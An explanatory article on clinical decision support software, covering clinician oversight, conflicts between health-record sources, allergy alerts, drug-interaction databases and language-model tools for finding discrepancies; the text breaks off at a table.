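# Clinical decision support AI: conflicting data, uncertain cases and clinician oversight

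## What is clinical decision support, and what does a clinician's oversight of it consist of?

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician alerts, information or recommendations about a particular patient's care. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) describes its traditional form as a program that matches one patient's characteristics against a store of medical knowledge and presents the result to a clinician, who then decides. People use the term loosely. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), repeats an older list that runs from reminders and order sets (ready-made bundles of orders for one condition) to documentation templates and diagnostic support. US law exempts some of this software from the FDA's regulation of medical devices, and the FDA calls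 the exempt software Non-Device CDS.

The first well-known systems, such as MYCIN, date from the 1970s. They were separate from the hospital's other computer systems, took a lot of time to use and were rarely used outside universities. Most current CDS runs inside the electronic health record and takes its inputs from this database, where a hospital keeps its notes, test results and orders.

### Rules, risk scores and language models

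The simplest form of clinical decision support is a fixed rule that shows a warning if the record contains one thing and the clinician orders another. For example, if a doctor orders amoxicillin for a patient whose allergy list includes penicillin, a drug-allergy alert opens before the order goes through. Alerts about prescriptions are among the most widespread kinds of decision support. A fixed rule is predictable because somebody wrote it in advance and anybody can read it, but it depends entirely on the field it checks. Sutton and colleagues describe a rule that prompted doctors to vaccinate patients who had lost their spleen and so were prone to certain infections. The rule checked the problem list, which is the record's summary of a patient's conditions. Of the patients whose records contained the word "splenectomy", 71% did not have it on that list, so the rule could not trigger an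 alert for them.

Statistical prediction replaces the written rule with a pattern that a program extracts from the records of past patients. The usual product is a risk score, such as a number for how likely a ward patient is to deteriorate. Systems of this kind had yet to reach widespread use in 2020, according to Sutton and colleagues, but most US hospitals now have them. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 71% of hospitals had predictive models in their record systems in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. The share was 86% among hospitals that belonged to a larger group and 37% among independent ones. These figures include models that forecast missed appointments or help with billing. Among the hospitals with a predictive model, about 90% used one to estimate risks for inpatients, but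 only about 45% used one to recommend treatments. The figures come from hospitals' own reports, and about half of those invited replied.

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text that generates text in reply to a written request. Unlike a fixed rule, it can work from free-text notes and draft a recommendation in sentences. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a Kenyan clinic in which a clinician had diagnosed a 25-year-old woman with only acute rhinitis. The model's reply pointed to signs of anaemia in her blood count and suggested iron deficiency as a cause, and the clinician added this to her record.

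How much of this is in use in 2026 depends on what one counts. According to the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of US physicians work with at least one AI application. The better-known figure from the same survey, 81%, adds the 9% who were unsure which applications their practice offered. *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI*, a 2026 review, gives 81% as the share of physicians who use AI, but includes a caveat that this counts documentation and scheduling tools. The survey's figures for individual uses are more informative. They show that 39% of physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care, three times the share in 2024, while 28% used it to summarise patients' charts and 17% used it to help with diagnosis.

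Much of the growth has come from services that answer medical questions outside the patient's record. The largest in the US, OpenEvidence, had 703,265 active users in June 2026, up from 355 in January 2024, according to a JAMA study summarised in TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* About a third of physicians' queries concerned treatment and management, and 14% diagnosis. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence and the company supplied the data, which is less worrying for a user count than it would be for a judgment of accuracy. A general question about a drug is not quite CDS in the sense above, since it need not concern a particular patient. The distinction is becoming less clear, however, because the company now offers hospitals free deployment across their whole systems, with a connection to the health record, as Hughes (2026)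 reports in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*.

Language models inside electronic health records are less common, but they are past the experimental stage. TechTarget's *Survey: A third of U.S. hospitals are early adopters of genAI* reports that 31.5% of surveyed US hospitals were early adopters of generative AI (software that produces text or other content) within their record systems in 2024. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (2025) describes a hospital that piloted a model with 28 physicians, 64% of whom used it daily, and then opened it to the whole institution, where 1,028 people used it. This is evidence that doctors will use such a tool, but the study did not measure clinical outcomes.

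### One recommendation, from data to action

The Kenyan system is a convenient example because Agweyu and colleagues documented every stage of it. It ran in 16 outpatient clinics of Penda Health, a private social enterprise, between July and September 2024. Most of the staff were clinical officers, who are licensed to diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians.

A recommendation depends on its input data, which at Penda were what staff had entered during the visit, with identifying details removed. Physicians who later reviewed a sample of the notes judged that 23% needed significant improvement or were totally inadequate. A person can first intervene at this stage, by correcting an entry or asking the patient, but this step is easy to overlook because no recommendation has appeared on the screen yet.

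The software then produces its output. At Penda, the clinician chose one of four standing instructions, such as a request for a full consultation or for a management plan only, and the system sent it with the visit data to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Nobody steps in during the seconds this takes, so people control this stage beforehand, when they choose the model, write the instructions or approve the rules. Some errors arise at this stage even when the note is sound. In one reply, the model misread "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. In another, it stated that a patient had no signs of dehydration, although the note did not mention hydration.

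The output may or may not then reach the clinician. At Penda it appeared only when the clinician pressed a button, which happened in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations. In July the share ranged from 29% at one clinic to 54% at another, so whether a patient's case went to the model depended partly on where she was seen. Other systems run automatically, and their designers must decide which results to display and how insistently. *The Impact of eHealth on the Quality and Safety of Health Care*, a 2011 overview, distinguishes active prompts, which require the user to act, from passive ones, which do not. The clinician cannot review results that the software withholds, and whoever set the conditions for display controls which results those are.

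At the fourth stage, the clinician accepts the recommendation, in whole or in part, or overrides it. Penda's clinical officers kept full authority over their decisions. A hospital could also let software place an order by itself, which is a question of how much autonomy to grant it. In 62% of the consultations that the reviewers examined, the clinician changed nothing in response to the model. These cannot all be counted as rejections, because advice that agrees with the existing plan also leaves the notes unchanged. In a hospital, a pharmacist may also check the order after the prescriber's decision, before the drug leaves the pharmacy.

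The last part of oversight is keeping a record of what happened. A useful record includes the recommendation, the clinician's response and the patient's later course, so that somebody can compare them. Many systems also ask clinicians why they did not follow a recommendation, which Sutton and colleagues support as long as the question is optional and easy to answer. At Penda, a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations and found potentially harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%). In 67 of those, some or all of the advice ended up in the clinician's final notes. Follow-up reviews found that it had not harmed any patients. These rates could be calculated only because the records included both the advice and the notes from before and after it. They apply to one 2024 model with one set of instructions, and a newer model might do better or worse in the same clinics.

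### What oversight can mean

Clinician oversight can mean quite different arrangements. In the one most people have in mind, a clinician considers every recommendation before anyone acts on it. This offers the most protection in principle, but in practice it depends on the clinician's time and attention. The FDA considers a clinician unlikely to have enough time to check the basis of a recommendation when the decision is critical and urgent. Even without that pressure, the check may be superficial. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026), 12 clinicians worked through complex written cases with language models. They mostly used the models to look things up or to confirm what they already thought, and they tended to scan a reply for one confirming detail and move on. A study session with 12 people cannot establish how common this is on a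 ward, but it does show that a clinician can see an output without reviewing it carefully.

In selective review, the software handles routine cases and a clinician examines those that meet some condition, such as low confidence in the answer or a dangerous drug. This directs the clinician's attention to the cases where it is expected to matter, but safety depends on how cases are selected. If the software is confident in a wrong answer and nothing else flags the case, no clinician will see it and catch the mistake.

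A later audit comes too late to help the patients whose records it covers, but it can lead a hospital to change or withdraw the software before it is used for others. Penda's panel examined a number of consultations equal to about 4% of those that had involved the tool, which was enough to estimate an error rate and identify typical mistakes. In a survey analysed by Chang and colleagues, 79% of US hospitals with predictive models said they evaluated or monitored models after introducing them. Only 58% said they did so for all or most of their models, and another 18% of respondents did not know whether their hospital did so at all.

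These arrangements can be combined, and discussions of how well they work often refer to overrides and deferrals. An override is a clinician's decision not to follow an alert or recommendation. It may be a mistake or what the patient needed, and it counts as appropriate if experts later judge it clinically justified. A deferral occurs when the software is designed to hand a case, or one question within it, to a clinician instead of answering.

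Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. A doctor may follow wrong advice, or may miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Alert fatigue is a decline in attention to alerts after frequent exposure to unhelpful ones. According to Sutton and colleagues, clinicians who see too many trivial warnings start to dismiss warnings regardless of importance. Automation bias leads doctors to accept too much, while alert fatigue leads them to dismiss too much, and the same doctor could plausibly suffer from both in a single shift. A low or high override rate therefore does not, by itself, show whether clinicians are overseeing the system well.

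### An invented case: choosing an antibiotic

The following patient is invented, but the task is realistic for CDS. The FDA's examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

A 68-year-old woman on a general ward has pneumonia and needs an antibiotic. She is stable, so her doctor has time to check a record or ask her a question before choosing. The hospital's software can read her chart and the relevant guidelines and recommend a drug and a dose. It has the following to work from:

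- Her allergy list has the entry "penicillin, reaction unknown".
- A note from two years ago records that she finished a course of amoxicillin, which is itself a penicillin, without trouble.
- This morning's kidney result is much worse than last week's. The kidneys clear many antibiotics from the body, so the right dose, and sometimes the right drug, depends on how well they are working.
- The hospital's local guideline and the national guideline have different first-choice drugs for her condition.

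A simple drug-allergy rule checks the allergy list but not the old note, so it would produce a warning as soon as the doctor ordered a penicillin. A language model could also find the note, and could draft a fluent recommendation from either entry.

The case raises two questions. The first is which source the recommendation should rest on when the allergy list conflicts with the note, last week's kidney result with this morning's, or the local guideline with the national one. The second is whether the software should recommend a drug at all, or leave some or all of the choice to the doctor.

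## Where do the sources behind a recommendation disagree?

Sources conflict when two or more inputs to a recommendation cannot all be right or cannot all be followed. The inputs may be entries in the patient's record, test results, the patient's own statements, or references such as guidelines and drug databases. If one entry gives a patient's weight as 58 kg and another from the same morning gives 85 kg, at least one of them is wrong. Most conflicts inside a patient's record are of this kind. If two guidelines recommend different antibiotics, both may be sound, but the doctor still has to choose one, and this is often the problem when references conflict.

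### Notes and structured fields

A health record holds much of its information twice, once in structured fields as coded or numerical entries, such as prescriptions and laboratory values, and once in notes as free text. The vaccination rule for patients without a spleen failed because the structured fields and the notes did not match.

In *Towards Error-Free EHRs*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how often the two versions differ. Trained annotators checked 105 notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, item by item against the database's tables. Some items were simple values or doses. Others needed interpretation, such as a mention of anaemia, which the annotators compared with the patient's haemoglobin results. Of 8,042 items, 2,195 (27%) did not match the tables. The rate was about 16% in physicians' notes and 17% in nurses' notes, but 42% in discharge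 summaries, which tell the next doctor what happened in hospital.

In about half of the mismatches, the tables had nothing that corresponded to the note. This was especially common with nursing notes, so software that reads only structured fields will miss some of what nurses see. When the table and the note did contradict each other, they usually differed in a single detail, most often a time. A wrong start time for a drug may be harmless, but it matters if a doctor needs to know how many days of an antibiotic the patient has had.

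*Can dental EHR data support a learning health system?* compared coded and written diagnoses in dental records at two sites. Each format matched an expert standard only about half the time. The written notes were slightly more accurate, but clearly so at only one site.

Some of these errors come from copied text. Clinicians often paste parts of an earlier note into a new one, sometimes with small changes, and an old mistake then reappears under a new date. *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a project that worked with seven cancer research teams to build a tool for extracting data from patient notes. Some of the researchers preferred a patient's most recent note because it often contained everything they needed, but copied errors end up there too. The project shows that this happens but can't establish how often.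 Five notes with the same statement may therefore reflect a single observation that was copied four times.

### Old entries and new ones

Some entries were correct when written. One of the researchers who worked with Sivaraman and colleagues wanted each patient's cancer stage both at diagnosis and at the latest visit, because a patient with early disease may later develop metastases (tumours elsewhere in the body). The two stages conflict only if the software ignores their dates, but notes often give dates vaguely. For example, "six months ago" is accurate on the day a doctor types it and becomes less accurate each time somebody copies it into a later note.

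An allergy list can disagree with the rest of a patient's record. A patient mentions a childhood rash, a nurse enters "penicillin", and the entry can stay for decades because nobody is responsible for checking it. If a doctor later prescribes penicillin and the patient has no reaction, the evidence goes into another part of the record and the allergy list stays the same.

Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, looked for this evidence for all 101,492 drug-allergy alerts that prescribers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital received in 2023. The alerts concerned 9,111 patients. For each alert, they compared the drug the prescriber ordered with the entry on the patient's allergy list. They then searched the administration records, which log the doses that staff actually give, for an earlier dose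 of the same drug given to that patient.

Only 9.7% of the alerts were for the exact drug on the patient's allergy list. Another 65.8% were for a different drug in the same class, such as codeine for a patient with a listed morphine allergy, and the rest were for drugs less closely related to the listed one.

The second comparison showed that in 71,357 cases (70%) the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert. This figure includes doses given before anybody entered the allergy, which are poor evidence of tolerance because one of them may have caused the reaction that led to the entry. A better figure is 52%, the share of all alerts in which staff had given the drug after the allergy was on the list. In 56% of all alerts, the patient received the drug again on a new order after 2023.

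Masud and colleagues conclude that the hospital could suppress between 52% and 70% of its allergy alerts. The lower figure is more defensible, but it also has weaknesses. The researchers inferred that patients tolerated a drug because staff had given it, and did not check whether they reacted afterwards. Staff might never have recorded a delayed rash. Some drugs, such as vancomycin, can also cause a reaction in a patient who tolerated them before. The figure is a share of alerts rather than patients, and the average patient accounted for 11 alerts, so patients with many repeated orders have a large effect on the total. More than half of the alerts concerned opioids, and the proportion that could be suppressed might be quite different for antibiotics.

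Evidence that an alert was unnecessary also does not always mean that the allergy entry behind it is wrong. A patient with a codeine entry who has taken morphine safely may still react to codeine, so her earlier doses show only that the morphine alert was unnecessary. Other entries accurately describe a reaction but record a side effect as an allergy. Nausea and vomiting, which are usually side effects, were among the most common reactions behind the alerts that prescribers overrode. A patient who felt sick after a drug may still be able to take it again.

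### Other institutions and the patient's own account

The Alabama researchers worked with one hospital's records, but most patients have records in several places. Bakor and Ramírez (2026), in *Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation*, compared the allergy sections of a hospital system and a primary care system in Madrid for 223 patients. For 94 patients, only the hospital system had an allergy entry, and for 36, only the primary care system did. Both had entries for 88 patients, but for 12 of them the two systems listed entirely different drugs. For the remaining five patients, an allergy appeared only in free text. The two systems therefore agreed at least partly for 76 patients, about a third.

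The study also gives a Cohen's kappa of −0.25, which is misleading here. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, so a negative value suggests that the systems agreed less often than chance would predict. But the study included only patients with an allergy on record, which left almost nobody for whom both systems could correctly show none, and kappa falls when one kind of agreement is nearly impossible. The researchers also found their patients through the hospital's records, which probably inflated the hospital-only group. The plain counts are a better guide, and they still show poor agreement.

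The main technical cause is that the two systems do not synchronise, so somebody has to enter each allergy twice. One patient in the study had a known allergy to amoxicillin that nobody had entered in the electronic record, so no alert appeared. Staff gave the drug, and the patient went into anaphylactic shock. Many of the Alabama alerts, by contrast, came from allergy entries that were too broad or out of date.

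Medication lists can disagree after a hospital stay. Suppose a hospital doctor stops a blood pressure drug because it is harming the patient's kidneys. If nobody compares the hospital's list with the family doctor's and agrees on one, the family doctor's list will still include the drug and the pharmacy may keep supplying it. Software that reads both lists then has to determine whether the patient is taking the drug, and the patient may be the only person who knows.

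Patients' accounts are more reliable for some conditions than for others. *Discordance Between Electronic Health Records and Self-Reported Data* compared survey answers with health records and found only fair agreement for traumatic brain injury but much closer agreement for colorectal cancer. Doctors diagnose and record colorectal cancer in a fairly standard way, and patients tend to understand that they have it. Brain injuries may be missing from records, and patients vary in how they report them. So when a patient mentions an old head injury that isn't in her chart, the missing entry is weak evidence that she is mistaken.

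### One test or image against another

Two test results can differ even when neither is wrong. They may be in different units. Laboratories report creatinine, a waste product that doctors use to judge kidney function, in milligrams per decilitre in the US and in micromoles per litre in many other countries. A result of 1.2 milligrams per decilitre is about 106 micromoles per litre, so a program that mixes up the units would show a drastic change in a stable patient. Laboratories also use different methods, so a small difference between results from two laboratories doesn't necessarily mean that the patient's condition has changed.

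Tests may also measure slightly different things. A scan shows the size and position of a suspicious area, while a biopsy shows the kind of cells in the tissue the doctor removed. A researcher who worked with Sivaraman and colleagues explained that the first sign of a returning cancer might be in a biopsy, a scan or a clinician's note, so finding the date of recurrence means comparing all three. Another researcher found two conflicting stages for a cancer in a single pathology report, one in the diagnostic section and one in the patient's clinical history, and would have used the one in the diagnostic section.

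*Real-world evidence on data quality in precision oncology platforms* compared a tumour registry with hospital records and found that cancer stage matched in 72.8% of cases, differed in 17.0% and was missing in 10.2%. The patient's sex never differed, although it was sometimes missing. The 17% probably includes some mistakes and some legitimate differences, because doctors estimate a clinical stage from examinations and scans and may assign a different, pathological stage after examining the tissue.

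### Drug-interaction databases

Software that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations usually takes its warnings from a reference database, and hospitals can choose between several. Three comparisons suggest that the choice matters a lot. In *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) checked 130 real prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates against three databases. In *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources*, Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues (2022) compared the drug pairs in three whole databases, including the *British National Formulary* (BNF) and the Thesaurus of the French medicines agency. The third comparison, *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis*, used the drugs of patients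 with that disease.

| Comparison | Databases | Interacting pairs in at least one | Pairs in all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareef and colleagues | Micromedex, Lexicomp, Drugs.com | 1,143 | 107 (9.4%) |
| Kontsioti and colleagues | BNF, Thesaurus, Micromedex | 121,351 | 6,970 (5.7%) |
| *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions* | Stockley's, Drugs.com, MediQ | 1,684 | 318 (18.9%) |

Part of the gap arises because the BNF and the Thesaurus cover only medicines licensed in their own country, while Micromedex covers many more. Kontsioti and colleagues therefore repeated the count with only the 690 ingredients that had interactions in all three databases. The overlap rose only to 15.6%, and more than half of the remaining pairs still appeared in just one database. The missing pairs tended to be less serious or less well documented, though not always. For example, Micromedex had no entry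 for tadalafil with voriconazole, although voriconazole increases the body's exposure to tadalafil.

Databases that list the same pair of drugs may still give different advice about it. In the Emirati study, 107 pairs appeared in all three databases, and 39 of them had the same severity rating in each. Micromedex rated 65 of the 107 as major, compared with 17 in Lexicomp. In one of the sharpest contrasts, Micromedex advised against combining atorvastatin, which lowers cholesterol, with dabigatran, which prevents blood clots, while Lexicomp and Drugs.com rated the interaction as minor and advised no action. Micromedex and Lexicomp both graded the evidence as good, so their evidence grades do not explain the opposite advice. A hospital that switched from one database to another would change the warnings its doctors see for the same drugs and patients.

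These figures may somewhat overstate the disagreement, because Shareef and colleagues had to fit each database's wording into a common scale, and "use with caution" in one product may mean nearly the same as "monitor" in another. They also did not check which warnings corresponded to actual harm, so their results don't show which database is most accurate.

The editors of these databases have no shared definition of a "major" interaction, and they assess evidence and update their entries in different ways. Kontsioti and colleagues add that commercial publishers may include too many interactions because they fear legal liability for leaving one out. Disagreements can also depend on the edition. The 2019 edition of the Thesaurus gave the combination of the painkiller tramadol and the antidepressant paroxetine its lowest severity rating, while the BNF rated it as severe. The next edition of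 the Thesaurus raised the rating to "not recommended".

### Guidelines

Conflicts between guidelines are harder to count than conflicts between databases, because a recommendation usually comes with conditions. Two guidelines may agree on the drug but differ on the dose, the length of treatment or which patients should have it. Some differences arise because one committee wrote before an important trial and the other after. In other cases, the committees had different patients in mind, or one wanted the best result for the individual while the other also wanted to limit cost or antibiotic resistance.

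Blood pressure targets are a well-known example. In 2017 the American College of Physicians recommended a systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) below 150 for most people aged 60 or over. Later that year the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association recommended a target below 130 for most older adults living in the community. Both committees had the results of SPRINT, a large trial in which intensive treatment prevented heart disease and deaths but caused more episodes of low blood pressure and fainting. The committees differed largely over how to weigh the extra benefit against the harms and the burden of more drugs.

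### Which conflicts have a correct answer?

In an error of fact, at least one source is wrong about something that has a correct answer, such as whether the patient takes a blood pressure drug. A phone call may settle it, though the answer may be hard to find and the record alone may not establish it. In a real disagreement, both sources may have every fact right but weigh benefits and harms differently. More evidence can narrow the gap, for instance by showing how often intensive treatment causes falls, but neither that evidence nor a program searching the record can determine how many falls are worth one fewer heart attack.

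Many conflicts mix questions of fact with questions of judgment. Whether atorvastatin makes dabigatran more dangerous is a factual question, even if nobody has settled it yet, but how large a risk justifies changing the prescription is a judgment. Two guidelines can also appear to disagree in principle when one of them is just out of date.

The case of the woman with pneumonia involves both sorts of conflict. Her allergy entry and the note about amoxicillin disagree on a question of fact, whether she can take penicillins safely. The completed course is fairly strong evidence that she can. Much depends on provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from, who entered it and when. If someone added the allergy entry after that course, it may describe a more recent reaction.

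Her kidney results also differ on a question of fact, but both were probably correct when they were taken. The error would be using last week's result to calculate today's dose. Unless the laboratory made a mistake or mixed up the samples, the dose should be based on this morning's result.

If the two guidelines are both current, their first choices may differ for good reasons. The hospital's committee may know that local bacteria often resist the drug the national guideline prefers, or it may accept a slightly higher risk of treatment failure to keep a powerful antibiotic in reserve. The woman's chart can't show which of these priorities is correct, so someone with the authority to set hospital policy has to decide which guideline the software should follow.

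## How can software resolve a conflict between sources?

The simplest method is fixed precedence, in which the designers rank the sources in advance and the software uses the highest-ranked one that has an answer. A hospital might rank laboratory results above notes, so that if a doctor's note and the laboratory's entry give different haemoglobin values, the software uses the laboratory's. This is usually sensible, because the doctor was probably copying the laboratory's figure. One of the cancer researchers who worked with Sivaraman and colleagues followed a similar rule, taking the date of diagnosis from pathology specimens and never from a clinician's note.

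Fixed precedence fails when the higher-ranked source is wrong. If the laboratory mixed up two patients' samples and a doctor wrote this in a note, the software would still use the laboratory's value. Fixed precedence can also fail when the higher-ranked source is empty, as the tables often were in the comparison by Kwon and colleagues. Software that ranks tables above notes and treats an empty field as a "no" would ignore a rash that a nurse had described in a note. Some rankings are hard to apply. Another of the cancer researchers wanted to rely on the diagnostic section of each pathology report, but not every report has clearly separate sections.

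### Using the newest entry

A recency rule uses the newest entry. It suits the pneumonia patient's kidney results, because kidney function can change within days and each test measures it again.

The same rule fails for her allergy. An allergy often lasts for years, so an old report of a reaction still matters, and a new entry may not reflect a new observation. If a nurse copies "penicillin" from the old list into this morning's admission form, that entry becomes the newest and would outrank the course of amoxicillin the patient finished two years ago. The rule would also erase a real allergy if a hurried doctor typed "no known allergies".

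It may also be unclear which entry is newest. A hospital may treat a patient in January and send the discharge summary in February, so a recent document can describe an old event. *Generated Context versus Governed State* (Pissarra and Souza, 2026) proposes storing four times with each item: when the event happened, when somebody documented it, when the software received it and when the software first took it into account. The paper is a design argument from a company that builds such systems and has no test results, but a rule that favors the newest entry needs at least the first two times.

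Memory systems for general-purpose chatbots often replace an older fact with the user's latest statement. Pugh, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents*, consider this unsafe for health data. They instruct their system's language model to give less weight to a two-year-old medication list, but to treat an allergy entry as authoritative however old it is. This protects patients with real allergies, but it also preserves false entries. At the Alabama hospital described earlier, about half of the allergy alerts concerned drugs that staff had given the patient after the allergy was recorded.

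### Weighing sources by provenance

Clinicians who review records rarely follow a single ranking of sources. The researchers in Sivaraman and colleagues' project considered the type of note, the section, the date and whether the information came from their own institution. They decided case by case and expected other clinicians and projects to settle conflicts differently.

These judgments were difficult to turn into instructions. The project's software at first let researchers choose notes by writing database queries, but most could not understand or edit the queries, and even the technical staff often struggled to express what the clinicians meant by a reliable note. One researcher doubted that software could settle conflicts at all, because "a human would always have to double check". These teams were extracting complicated cancer histories for research, and a narrower question in patient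 care may be easier. For example, a hospital could reasonably decide that a specialist's allergy test outweighs an allergy entry that names no reaction.

Provenance also shows where the evidence is weak. The pneumonia patient's allergy entry says "reaction unknown", so whoever made it may have had little information. The note about amoxicillin is better evidence if she took the drug in hospital, where nurses log each dose. If her family doctor prescribed it, the record may contain only her later statement that she finished the tablets. A ranking can put these sources in order, but software needs probabilities to represent how strongly the note counts against the entry.

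### Calculating the probability of an allergy

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. To apply it to the allergy conflict, the software needs three inputs. The values here are illustrative, and a real hospital would have to measure its own:

- 10% of patients with a penicillin entry are truly allergic.
- Among those who are truly allergic, 5% have a record of an uneventful course of a penicillin.
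- Among those who are not allergic, 60% have such a record.

The figure is 5% rather than zero because records contain errors. Somebody may have filed the note in the wrong patient's chart, or the patient may have had a reaction that nobody wrote down.

Imagine 10,000 patients with a penicillin entry. Of these, 1,000 are allergic, and 50 of them have a record of an uneventful course. The other 9,000 are not allergic, and 5,400 of them have such a record. The woman belongs to the combined group of 5,450 patients with the record, of whom 50 are allergic. Her probability of allergy is therefore 50 divided by 5,450, or about 0.9%. As a formula:

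P(allergic, given the note) = (0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 0.009

If the note is less reliable, and 30% of truly allergic patients have one like it, the group instead includes 300 allergic patients out of 5,700, and her probability of allergy is about 5%. The note is then only twice as common among patients without an allergy as among those with one, rather than 12 times as in the first example, so it should change the software's estimate much less.

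The result also depends on the starting figure. If her entry described throat swelling minutes after a dose, the software might start from 50% instead of 10%, and the result would be about 8% with the more reliable note and 33% with the less reliable one. The calculation does not apply in this form if someone added the allergy entry after the amoxicillin course, because a safe course cannot rule out a later reaction.

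Copied notes can badly distort the result. Suppose two notes record the same course of amoxicillin and the software treats them as independent. It would count the factor of 12 twice, and the estimated probability of allergy would fall from 0.9% to about 0.08%. But if a doctor pasted the second note from the first, it would be in the chart whether or not the patient is allergic, so it adds no evidence and the probability should stay at 0.9%. Two separate courses would be much better evidence than two notes about one course. The software therefore has to trace each statement to its origin before combining them, which is difficult when doctors edit what they paste.

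This method's main weakness is its inputs. A hospital would need allergy tests on a representative sample of patients to estimate how many entries are real, and an audit to estimate how often its notes are wrong. The Alabama data can't provide these estimates, because the researchers did not check whether patients reacted to the later doses. Without the tests and audit, a precise-looking result may rest on guesses, but the calculation can still show which guesses matter. In this case, the doctor would learn most by finding out whether the course happened and what the original reaction was.

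The choice of drug depends on the alternatives as well as the probability of allergy. A 5% risk may be too high if another antibiotic would work equally well, but it may be acceptable if the alternative is much worse for her.

### Checking notes against tables

A language model can read free text, so it can look for conflicts that a fixed rule would miss. Kwon and colleagues built EHR-Inspector, a program that uses a language model to compare a note with the tables. It divides the note into passages and converts phrases such as "postoperative day 3" into dates. It then picks out the items that should have a counterpart in the tables and sets aside those about past illnesses or future plans. For each remaining item, the model searches the tables and labels the item consistent or inconsistent.

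The researchers tested it on the intensive-care notes that their annotators had checked by hand. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, gave the best results. Under the more lenient of two scoring schemes, the program found and correctly labelled 77% of the items in discharge summaries, 80% in physicians' notes and 73% in nurses' notes. With GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller OpenAI model, the figures were all 30% or lower. MedGemma 27B, which Google developed for medical use, did worse on all three kinds of note than Qwen3 32B, a general model of similar size.

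These scores count every item, including the many that matched the tables. About 84% of the items in physicians' notes were consistent, so a program that found every item and labelled them all consistent would score 84% without detecting any conflicts. A score of 80% is therefore weak evidence that the tested program finds conflicts. On discharge summaries, where only 58% of items were consistent, it scores higher than labelling every item consistent would.

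For each model, the researchers sorted 100 errors by type. The most common was a premature conclusion, in which the model stopped searching before it had enough evidence. In the pneumonia patient's case, a model that looked for amoxicillin only in her prescriptions might miss a log of the doses in another table and report that the note had no support.

### Comparing a patient's statements with the record

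Pugh and colleagues at the health technology company Verily studied conflicts between the health record and what patients mention in conversation, in the setting of a coaching service where patients exchange text messages about exercise. For example, a patient explaining why she walked less this week might mention that she has stopped taking a drug her record lists as current.

One system keeps the patient's statements separate from the medical record. GPT-4o first extracts facts from the conversation, then compares each one with the record and labels it as agreeing with the record, contradicting it, missing from it or clinically irrelevant. It also rates how serious any discrepancy is and cites the entries involved.

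The researchers had real messages from 26 patients, but these contained few clinical details. They therefore paired each patient with a synthetic medical record and used another language model to write 243 additional conversations, each with a planned discrepancy. GPT-4o detected 84.4% of the discrepancies when it received a correct list of facts from each conversation, and 70.8% when it had to extract the facts itself. For the discrepancies marked as critical to safety, the rates were 86.7% and 75.9%.

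Most of this loss occurred during extraction. The model sometimes merged a remark about a particular drug into a general statement about the patient's lifestyle and dropped the drug's name, so the second step had nothing to compare with the record. The second step detected the conflict in all six allergy scenarios when the facts were supplied, but in only four when the model extracted them. Six cases are too few for a reliable rate.

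A newer model, GPT-5.4, detected fewer discrepancies because it more often labelled a statement as an agreement or as irrelevant. It detected 73.3% with the facts supplied and 56.4% without them. However, its summaries were more faithful to the conversation and had fewer duplicates. A hospital that changes the model behind its software should repeat the test for missed conflicts instead of assuming that the new model will find more.

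The planned discrepancies may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, and a language model rather than a clinician decided which were critical to safety. "Discrepancy" is also used broadly. Of the 205 that GPT-4o detected with the facts supplied, it labelled 176 as gaps and only 29 as contradictions. Whoever deploys the system must decide what to do about them because, like EHR-Inspector, it can find a conflict without determining which source is right.

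### When a language model reads conflicting evidence

Many medical tools retrieve documents and pass them to a language model, which writes an answer based on them. If the documents disagree, the answer may follow one side without mentioning the other. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), which examines groups of language models that discuss a case together, has a useful test for this. A model fails if its conclusion matches one side of a factual contradiction and it neither acknowledges nor refutes the other. For example, if one model reported a shadow on the left lung and another reported clear lungs, a summary that included the shadow without mentioning the disagreement would fail.

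*ARCagent* (2026) gives an example from chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS). Guidelines disagree about graded exercise therapy, in which patients increase their activity in fixed steps. NICE, the body that issues guidelines for England, advised against it in 2021. Grok-4.20, a model from xAI, described the therapy as an established approach and did not mention the NICE guideline or the disagreement. The model was working without retrieved documents, so it may have failed to recall the guideline rather than ignored it. Either way, a doctor reading the answer would not learn from it that guidelines disagree. The example comes from the developers of a competing system, which displayed the conflicting guidelines side by side.

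Two studies tested how models answer health questions when given conflicting documents. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) has 920 test cases, each with a yes-or-no health question and two web pages, one that supports the correct answer and one that contradicts it. It tested models with neither page, with one page, and with both pages in each order. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) repeated the test with six smaller models that anyone can download. The table shows the share of correct answers.

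| Documents supplied | GPT-4o (Zhang and colleagues) | Average of six models (Han and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
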